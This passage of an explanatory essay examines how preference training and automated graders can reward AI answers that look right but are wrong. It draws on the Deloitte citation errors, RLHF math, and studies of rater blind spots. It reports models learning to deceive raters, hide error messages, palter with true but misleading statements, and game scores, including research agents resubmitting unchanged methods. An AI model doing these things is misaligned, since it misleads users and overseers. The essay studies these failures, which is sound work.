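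They also marked as accurate some references to interviews and documents that Deloitte held on file. If the defence is right, the findings depend more on this unpublished material than on the academic references, but outside readers cannot check it.

Even if none of the false references supported a finding, they are still evidence of how carefully Deloitte worked. Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR and admitted that it had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". The same failure could have affected the analysis, which also used a language model, with DEWR's agreement, to examine the software's code. Replacing footnotes doesn't test that analysis. According to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), DEWR published another corrected version in February 2026, so the first corrections had not caught everything.

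Rudge told the Australian Financial Review that nobody could trust the recommendations, because AI had done the core analysis. But Rudge hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate when speaking to The Guardian, because its conclusions agreed with other evidence. Both views can be right. The Commonwealth ombudsman had separately found hundreds of penalties unlawful, which is good reason to think the system had serious problems. However, the government paid Deloitte for independent evidence, and agreement with the ombudsman doesn't show that Deloitte's own work was sound.

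A Canadian province has defended another Deloitte report in a similar way. FIPA's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* recounts that at least four citations in the province's health workforce plan did not exist, and that the health department replied that the plan's long-term value lay in its model for forecasting staff numbers. The false citations did not affect the model if it used only employment records, but if it took a retirement rate from one of the nonexistent papers, someone needs to find a real figure and rerun the forecasts.

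## What does a reward model learn when raters can check only part of an answer?

The Australian officials who reviewed Deloitte's footnotes caught the broken links but missed the invented book. People who rate AI answers face the same difficulty because they have limited time to check them. Their ratings also affect later answers, because developers use the ratings to train the model.

### From comparisons to a score

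Developers call the usual method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. From many such choices, the developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

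The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the predictions. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

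Next, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually limit how far the language model may move from its starting version. Raters don't see most of the answers written at this stage, so they can't correct a bad score.

### What a missed error costs

Suppose raters compare two answers about the appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs. Both cite the right rule, but one gives a deadline of 30 days and the other gives 60. Raters who check only the rule number see no difference and choose at random. Each answer wins half the time, so the reward model gives them the same score and doesn't penalize the wrong deadline.

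Now suppose that one rater in ten notices the wrong deadline. The sound answer wins 55% of the comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 0.2 points. If 95% of raters prefer a right rule number to a wrong one, the right number adds 2.9 points. A wrong rule number then lowers the score about 15 times as much as a wrong deadline, even though the wrong deadline is the error that could lose the appeal.

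A missed error can even pay. The sound answer might be longer because it explains the exception for federal agencies. If 60% of the raters who miss the error prefer the shorter answer, the sound one wins only 46% of comparisons and gets the lower score. Collecting a million more comparisons from similar raters would only measure that 46% more exactly. (A reward model could still do better than its raters on a particular question, if it learned from easier cases that wrong deadlines are bad and could recognise this one.)

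Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed a similar problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a rater sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whatever seems better given that belief. With unlimited comparisons, training favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater. They prove that if this isn't the best behaviour, the trained system must show at least one of two faults. The first, deceptive inflation, is making raters overestimate its work more than the best system would. The second, overjustification, is sacrificing real value to stop raters from underestimating its work.

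"When Your AIs Deceive You" illustrates inflation with an AI assistant that installs software and can discard error messages. A rater who rarely suspects a hidden failure prefers a clean log to one that shows an error, so training rewards hiding the error. Overjustification appears when raters are too suspicious. The assistant then prints a long log that the user doesn't want, because the rater would take silence to mean that nothing was installed. A legal answer might have the same fault if it gives five citations for a point that one rule settles, and the extra citations reassure raters but crowd out an exception to the rule.

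The theorem applies only when the behaviour that looks best to raters isn't the best behaviour, and it doesn't establish how often that happens or how much harm results. Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training algorithm information about what the rater could not see. In four small simulations, ordinary training never produced the best behaviour, while the corrected version produced it in three, once by luck. The correction requires knowing what raters believe about the parts they can't see, which is hard to find out for real people.

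### A toy example with a fixed budget

An invented example shows how a reward can rise while an answer gets worse. Suppose a model has one unit of effort to divide. A share e goes to checkable quality and the rest to judgment, and each brings diminishing returns:

True value = √e + √(1 − e)

Raters notice judgment only a little, so they give it a weight of 0.2 instead of 1:

Reward = √e + 0.2√(1 − e)

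With an even split, the reward is 0.85 and the true value is 1.41. The reward peaks at 1.02 when e = 0.96, but the true value there is only 1.18. Training has raised the reward by 20% and lowered the true value by 17%, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

For any weight w on judgment, the share of effort that earns the most reward is 1/(1 + w²).

| Weight raters give to judgment | Effort on checkable quality | True value |
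|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.34 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.41 |

If raters give judgment half its proper weight, the answer loses only 5% of its value. Most of the loss comes when they hardly notice judgment at all.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem among employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered workers who have several tasks or, like a model writing an answer, one task with several dimensions. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to test scores, so teachers may spend more time on test preparation and less on skills that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. According to MIT Sloan, Holmström later said that quality is harder to measure than quantity.

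Their remedy is to weaken the incentive, for instance by paying teachers a fixed salary. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the analysis to AI, using the example of a self-driving car. A developer can easily reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for accommodating other drivers.

The limit on how far training may move the model is probably the closest equivalent to a fixed salary in preference training. If training in the toy example stops at e = 0.8, the model gets about four fifths of the possible gain in reward with less than a third of the loss in true value. But a limit also holds back real improvements, and a developer can't tell from the reward alone where to set it.

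*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a reward model's score kept rising after true quality had begun to fall. The paper describes the measure of true quality as human preference, but the original experiment used another reward model in place of people. The result is therefore evidence that a score can diverge from the standard it is meant to approximate, but it doesn't show how soon this happens with human judges.

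Giving judgment its full weight may not be enough either. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that summing several rewards with fixed weights can steer training towards the easier ones, even when each reward is meaningful. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), which also builds on Holmström and Milgrom, argues that the structure of an AI system's performance measure is unusually transparent, which is one advantage over ordinary employment.

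### Is there really a fixed budget?

The toy example assumes that details and judgment compete, but training can make a model better at both. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call tasks substitutes when work on one makes the other harder, and complements when it makes the other easier. Reading Rule 4 to get its number right could complement judgment, since the reader may come across the 60-day paragraph.

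The conflict in this example disappears if half of the effort spent on details also helps judgment, so that judgment is worth √(1 − e + e/2). The reward and the true value are then both highest when all the effort goes to details, which gives a true value of 1.71, compared with 1.57 for an even split. The raters' weights are as distorted as before, but here they do no harm overall.

In the original example, a model with 44% more total effort would match the balanced model's true value of 1.41, even if it put 96% of its effort into details. Its judgment would still be much worse, and would catch up only at 13 times the balanced model's effort. So people could be right that a new model is better overall even though its conclusions are less reliable than the old one's.

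Whether details and judgment are complements probably depends on how the model gets the details. If it has to read the source, that reading can help with both. If a separate tool supplies the citation, the model can get the details right without processing the surrounding text, so work on one helps the other less.

### What raters notice

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimates how much weight raters give to different kinds of error. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them by language models, and another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the request lowered it much less.

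Refusals are also much easier to see than factual errors. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement among raters was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors.

Raters also let an answer's relevance affect how they judged its facts. The researchers included some answers that the same model had written to a different question. These were irrelevant, but there was no reason for them to contain more false statements. Raters still marked them as less factual, though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. This looks like a halo effect, but it doesn't show that a visible strength would make people rate the harder-to-judge parts more highly.

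In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who rated the answers. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of 300 answers. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

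The study has only preliminary evidence on whether RLHF makes a model sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. The two models differed in many other ways, so RLHF may not be the reason.

These crowdworkers missed factual errors, some of which they could presumably have found with a search. If raters don't check even the parts they can, they reward details that look right, whether or not they are. Preference training alone may therefore explain bad judgment better than accurate citations. The accuracy probably comes more from search tools and automatically computed rewards.

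### What people voted for in Search Arena

Citations were rare in the 2023 texts, but *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on answers that had them. When people asked a question on its website, the site showed them two answers from anonymous models that could search the web and asked which they preferred. In seven weeks, it gathered about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes, covering 13 models and users in 136 countries. The study appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

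To see which features went with winning, the researchers added them to the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form,

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + β × (A's lead on the feature)

A positive β means that when two models are equally strong, the answer with more of the feature tends to win. The researchers rescaled the features, so β applies to one unit on the new scale, not to one citation.

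| Feature | β | Chance of winning with a lead of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| More citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| More claims that the cited page supports | 0.285 | 57% |
| More claims to which the cited page is irrelevant | 0.273 | 57% |

Claims that the cited page contradicted had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations and may be influenced by the mere presence of citations.

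The researchers call their analysis purely correlational, so these numbers don't establish that irrelevant citations win votes. Longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, and the paper doesn't describe a control for length in the regression on support. A thorough answer might win because it covers more ground, and just happen to include some poor citations. Similar coefficients also don't mean that one irrelevant citation counts as much as one good one, because a unit may represent a different number of citations for each kind.

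The labels are uncertain too. The results on support come from about 780 conversations, in which a language model compared each claim with the cited page, and people checked only some of its labels. The researchers found that some irrelevant citations led to loosely related pages, while others accompanied inferences that went slightly beyond the source. Users may have found some of those inferences useful. The regression showed no effect for contradicted claims, but such claims may have been too rare for it to detect one.

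Other results suggest that users weren't just counting citations. Reasoning models tended to cite fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, yet two of the top three models, which all had average win rates above 60%, were reasoning models. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But the number of citations was most strongly linked to votes on questions that asked for analysis, where judgment matters a lot.

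The experiment that gave some participants random citations is better evidence about causation, and the effect it found on trust was small and uncertain. But a correlation can affect training even if it isn't causal, because a reward model learns whatever predicts votes. If irrelevant citations predict votes because thorough answers contain more citations of every kind, a reward model that can't detect thoroughness may reward irrelevant citations instead. If it rewards length, training will produce longer answers. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that others could train reward models on these votes, perhaps combined with objective measures such as whether sources support claims. They didn't train one themselves, so their study describes possible training data but doesn't show what training on it would produce.

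### An experiment that needed correcting

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. A small model based on Llama 2 answered questions about long stories. It chose between two answers to each question and argued for its choice. Raters had the full story and three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. Another small model wrote programs, which students had ten minutes to check.

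| Task | Rise in raters' approval | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the answers were correct. Before training, the story model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or used irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing.

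The programming task closely resembles a case where raters check only part of the work. In a pilot, students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

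But much of this evidence has not held up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported serious faults. During training, the software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input did not include the story at all. As a result, the model could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could score an argument only on how good it sounded.

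Chandna and colleagues repaired the version with the general reward model by supplying the full stories and switching to the newer Llama 3.1. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from supplying the full stories.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design, because real raters can't read everything either. That fairly describes a layperson rating a legal answer, and it could justify hiding the story from the reward model, but not cutting text that the answering model had to read. Without that text, no reward could have taught the model to answer correctly, so the flat accuracy is weak evidence about how raters' preferences affect a model.

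The repaired experiment supports the objection to the toy example. The reward model had learned from ordinary people's votes, yet training on its scores made answers much more accurate once the relevant text was available. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human raters, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing, which is what would matter to someone reading one.

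The researchers also didn't rerun the programming experiment, although they found that the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions and that a tight length limit might have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. These faults probably exaggerated the effect, but rewarding a model for passing two simple tests would still give it little reason to pass the rest.

### True statements that mislead

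Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later found a large effect in a different setting. Their paper, *Machine Bullshit*, takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that disregards the truth. They studied small Llama models trained to leave users satisfied right after a conversation. The models advised shoppers in a simulated marketplace, where the shopper could see a product's price but not its features. The table shows how often the Llama 3 model said that a product had the feature a shopper wanted.

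| What the model's information showed | Said yes before training | Said yes after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the model was more reliable about products that did have the feature, so a shopper who checked only those would have thought it had improved. But across all three situations, which were equally common in the test, the share of its yes answers that its information supported fell from 73% to 39%. Liang and colleagues compared these claims with the probabilities the model gave in multiple-choice questions and concluded that training had mainly changed what it claimed, not how well it could tell what was true.

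They also measured paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. An adviser palters by saying that a fund has had strong returns while leaving out its high risks. Anyone who looks up the returns will find them correct. In the marketplace, paltering became much more common after training, and the harm associated with it nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89, as measured by how well shoppers' decisions turned out. Paltering had been about as harmful as unsupported claims before training, but it did more harm than they did afterward.

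This is the closest evidence that training can produce accurate details alongside bad advice. But the setting was extreme, because shoppers couldn't check any feature before rating the model. On two other sets of questions, paltering rose by only about 4 and 8 percentage points. A language model identified the paltering, and people who labelled the same kinds of text often disagreed about what counted as misleading.

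Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' reactions has led deployed systems to mislead people. They think Wen and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about whether, or how much, training on paid raters' judgments does the same, and they call the two kinds of feedback importantly different. One reason may be that paid raters can check answers more thoroughly. In the appeal example, a user may click "thumbs up" on the 30-day answer within seconds, weeks before the deadline matters, while a paid rater with legal training and half an hour can read the rest of Rule 4.

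## Can automated graders reach the parts that need judgment?

A lawyer with half an hour can grade one answer about an appeal properly, but training a model takes very many grades. Developers therefore leave much of the grading to software, which is cheap and works without fatigue. This may remove the raters' blind spot or just move it elsewhere, depending on what the software compares an answer with and who chose the comparison.

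### A right answer from a wrong rule

A verifiable reward is a training signal that software computes by checking a model's output. In mathematics, the model attempts each problem many times, the software compares each final answer with an answer key, and training makes attempts like the matching ones more likely. In programming, the software runs tests on the model's code. Neither check covers the model's explanation, so a fluent one can't raise the reward.

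For the same reason, a right answer gets full marks even if the reasoning behind it is faulty. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4. Crossing out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong, so training on many different fractions would soon discourage this method. The check penalizes bad reasoning only if it leads to wrong answers on some training questions.

Suppose the training questions are about appeal deadlines, and a model wrongly believes that every federal civil appeal has a 60-day limit. It still gets the case against the Department of Veterans Affairs right. If nine in ten cases involve a federal agency, the model scores 90%, though its advice would make someone who had lost to a private company file a month late. If only half do, it scores 50%, and a model that considers who the opponent is scores twice as high. But whoever picks the questions has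 to know that the deadline depends on the opponent.

For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had human experts mark models' proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Models that did well in competitions with numerical answers mostly earned less than 5% of the points, though Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter. One common fault was to try a few small cases and assume, without proof, that the pattern continued. Doing this often gives the right answer when a problem asks only for a number.

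Models soon improved. In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with written proofs, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's later proof about the Navier–Stokes equations was far beyond olympiad level. The marks from early 2025 therefore don't reflect what current models can do, but they show how much a check of final answers can miss. Lean avoids this problem for formal proofs, but nobody has an equivalent for a legal argument or a medical recommendation.

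### Scoring one claim at a time

Most prose has no single final answer to compare with a key. Atomic fact-scoring instead checks one claim at a time, like the fact-checking method for medical answers. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, which are short claims that each make one point, and the score is the share of them that a source supports. If a source supports 18 of 20 claims, the text scores 90%.

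The appeal answer might split into four claims:

- The court entered judgment on May 1.
- The opponent is the Department of Veterans Affairs.
- Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets a default limit of 30 days.
- This person has 30 days to appeal.

The case file and the rule support the first three claims but not the last, so the answer scores 75%. Deleting the last claim raises the score to 100%, although many readers would then reach the wrong conclusion on their own. Adding the 60-day rule would leave the score at 100%, so this scoring method doesn't reward the chatbot for including the fact that matters most.

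The order of statements can mislead too, even when a grader that checks each statement separately would mark them all correct. Suppose a nurse reported a faulty pump and the hospital then dismissed the nurse. A summary that gives the events in that order suggests that the hospital punished the nurse for speaking up. If the summary instead reads "The hospital dismissed the nurse. The nurse reported a faulty pump," the nurse seems to be taking revenge for losing the job.

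Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark of such stories called MontageLie. They started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, and an algorithm shuffled them. The model then wrote the events up as a smooth story in the new order. Each summary produced four misleading versions, which differed in how thoroughly the algorithm had shuffled the events:

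shuffle degree = pairs of events in reversed order / all pairs of events

A summary with ten events has 45 pairs of events. The version that should be easiest to catch reverses 36 to 40 of those pairs, and the hardest version reverses only 3 to 6. People inspected 200 of the misleading versions and found that nearly all changed the meaning of the story while keeping its events intact.

The table gives the chance, as a percentage, that a grader scores a true summary above a misleading one. Ties count as half, so guessing would give 50.

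| Grader | Unit it checks | Easiest versions | Hardest versions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | Atomic fact | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | Sentence | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |

FactScore, which used GPT-4o mini to check claims, did no better than guessing. The same model did nearly 14 points better when it graded the whole text at once.

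The models Zheng and colleagues tested are all old now, and a current model would probably catch more of the misleading stories if it read them whole. A better model would help FactScore much less, because FactScore would still check each claim separately. Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, also checks the order of events, and beat the existing claim-by-claim methods by over 8%. It could tell the two stories about the nurse apart, but it still doesn't penalize omissions.

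### Who makes the judgment in a rubric

A rubric can penalize omissions, because it lists what a good answer should contain. A model judge, meaning a language model used as a grader, decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A lawyer might write this rubric for the appeal question.

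| Criterion | Weight | 30-day answer | 60-day answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites Rule 4(a)(1) | 2 | Met | Met |
| Counts from the entry of judgment | 1 | Met | Met |
| Suggests confirming the date with the court | 1 | Met | Met |
| Gives 60 days because a federal agency is a party | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 50% | 100% |

Without the fourth criterion, both answers would score 100%. That criterion turns a legal judgment into something a model can check by reading the answer. The lawyer has already made the judgment, and the model can apply it to thousands of attempts, so a rubric makes good use of an expert's time.

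But the lawyer has to foresee the mistakes. An answer could give the right deadline, wrongly add that a letter to the agency would pause it, and still score 100%. Training on the rubric could also teach a model to suggest confirming the date with the court in every answer, even when the reminder is unnecessary.

Some evidence suggests that training on rubrics helps. Models trained this way in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) scored higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, than models trained on a single overall mark from a model judge. But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which doctors wrote, so the result can't show whether the models' advice improved in ways that no criterion covers.

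Model judges also have blind spots. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a language model judged whether written statements were deceptive. Its judgments depended more on whether a statement was factually correct than on what the writer intended. When it wrongly called a deceptive text truthful, it often cited an honest tone or consistency, both of which a well-written but misleading legal answer has.

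If a model judge supplies the reward in training, its preferences can also shape the model being trained. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression and doesn't establish how the model came to behave that way.

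### Ten faults with good measures

Automated scores have worked well in some research on AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten faults in small models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and making claims that a given source does not support.

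For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train the small model for about half an hour and receive a score. Then it tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The score combined three to five benchmarks that measured the fault in different ways. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

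closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean. A method that achieves half of the possible improvement on each of three benchmarks scores 0.5. One that achieves 90%, 60% and 0% has the same ordinary average but scores 0. An agent therefore couldn't make up for ignoring one benchmark by doing very well on the easier ones, as a model can when a developer adds rewards together.

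The best methods also worked on measures that the agents had not seen. On a hidden benchmark for each fault, the top method beat the untrained model all ten times. The methods also helped in models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. That suggests a developer needs several different measures of the same quality to improve the model and not just its score.

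The agents also did better than people, though the comparison favoured the agents. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents found a higher-scoring method, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scores, each partly due to luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high.

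A few agents tried to exploit that luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. None of the 39 produced a method that the paper reports as its best.

As with a rubric, people did much of the judging before the grading began. They had decided what counts as deception or a false claim about a source, and had built benchmarks to measure both. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to faults that benchmarks or automated tools can measure, and warn that it may not extend to open-ended research.

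### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, also from August 2026) tested models on a task with no such measure, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The benchmark contains 92 pairs, and the right answer for each is the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred.

Researchers often disagree about proposals, so Baig and colleagues looked for cases with a clear preference. Ten researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, another researcher agreed with a given preference only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% when the first researcher was strongly confident. The benchmark uses only confident preferences with a score gap of at least two points, for which the estimated agreement is 77%.

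The models scored between 41% and 60%. Fable 5 did best and was the only model that improved consistently with more time to reason. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so guessing could explain the other models' scores, and small differences between models mean little. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably too large to be luck, though this is less certain because the same proposal can appear in as many as ten pairs.

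Much of that gap seems to come from the models judging each proposal by how well it answered the question it was responding to, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. The researchers' instructions told them not to focus on this, and the models saw the same instructions. But when two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that they had chosen on this basis 42% of the time, compared with 5% when the questions differed. In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors reports that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60%, the model was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs.

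When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs. It is easier to check whether a proposal answers its question than whether the research is worth doing, so the models may have relied on the easier test, as hurried raters do. The result also means that the models judge research better than the 60% figure suggests. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 was within about ten points of the researchers.

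A forum reader also objected that the researchers had discussed the proposals before giving their final scores, while the models had not. The author replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader thought neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The schedule allowed the researchers about six minutes to assess each proposal and four to discuss it.

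### When results come back

Research that software can score can also need judgment, so we can't simply conclude that AI does well at the first and badly at the second. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study had to use judgment to decide what to try next, and another benchmark tests that kind of choice directly.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The study measured how much compute a model needed to match the best attempt by a human expert. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Choosing an experiment requires weighing evidence and deciding what to leave out, so this result shows that models can do well at work that needs judgment.

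*TasteVal* and *TASTE* differ in several ways, any of which could explain the results. In *TasteVal*, a model that chose a poor experiment saw the result and could choose a better one, while in *TASTE* it got one chance and no feedback. *TasteVal* also scores outcomes, while *TASTE* scores agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. A model could disagree with them and still pick the project that would have taught people more.

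*IdeaTaste* (2026) helps a little to separate these explanations. Six models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compared with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but fell far behind on specific approaches. Software can apply a test like this at scale, so an automatic score isn't enough for models to do well. The score still depends on what researchers chose to pursue, so a brilliant idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would count against a model.

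| Study | Task | What decides the score | Feedback along the way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Find training methods | Benchmarks | Yes, for the AI only | AI beat people's first ideas |
| Sherburn | Choose and interpret experiments | Measured results | Yes | AI 2.3 times as efficient |
| Baig and colleagues | Choose between proposals | Researchers' preferences | No | AI 60%, people about 77% |
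| *IdeaTaste* | Write proposals | What people later published | No | AI far behind on specifics |

In these four studies, AI did well when it received feedback on measured results and badly when it had to match people's choices without feedback. The type of goal and the presence of feedback always changed together, so the studies can't show which matters more. Either way, the results don't divide neatly between work that can be checked and work that needs judgment.

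Advice to a layperson usually resembles the last two rows. The person with the appeal asks once, and nobody tells the chatbot that it gave the wrong deadline. Ordinary office work may be similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its index of AI capabilities.

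One of *TASTE*'s authors argued in the forum discussion that models will get much better at research with clear measures of success, because developers can train on those measures, but that nobody knows how much of the improvement will carry over to research without them. If little does, developers could end up with AI researchers that are excellent at some tasks and unreliable at others that look similar.

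*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this would be dangerous if AI systems did the research meant to make their successors safe. If the research failed outright, people would know they had no solution. But it could also look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems noticed, and developers would then be confident in an unsafe system. The paper argues that this could happen even if no AI system was trying to sabotage the work.

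The disagreements among the *TASTE* researchers suggest which errors a second reader might catch. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, which another look can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and settling many of those would require doing the research.

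## What gets people to examine the judgment as well as the facts?

Many errors of judgment take much longer to find than a misread proposal, and people often decide that looking for them isn't worth the effort. How well a remedy for over-reliance works therefore depends partly on whether it makes these errors easier to find or only reminds people that errors happen.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

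In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by checking. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the true exit of a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

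The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance in the largest ones, where solving the maze alone is hard but following a line is still fairly easy. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more, and so did higher pay for right answers. A court that makes lawyers certify what a case stands for similarly gives them more reason to check, but reading the case takes as long as before.

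Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They list 29 results from other studies. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI did alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed such a benefit from the explanation. Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification themselves, presumably knowing the results, so the pattern may be less consistent than it looks.

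On this account, a tool that confirms case names makes invented cases easy to catch, but misdescribed ones are as hard to catch as before because someone still has to read each opinion. A well-formed citation is not a safe substitute for that reading. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes research on a model that retrieved documents before answering. The model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

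### Passages from the source, or a model's explanation

A tool that finds the relevant passages can make it easier to check whether a source supports an AI answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 AI answers to questions about three science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had an explanation by a language model.

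| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | About 74% | About 81% | About 41% |
| Right answers rejected | About 9% | About 16% | About 2% |

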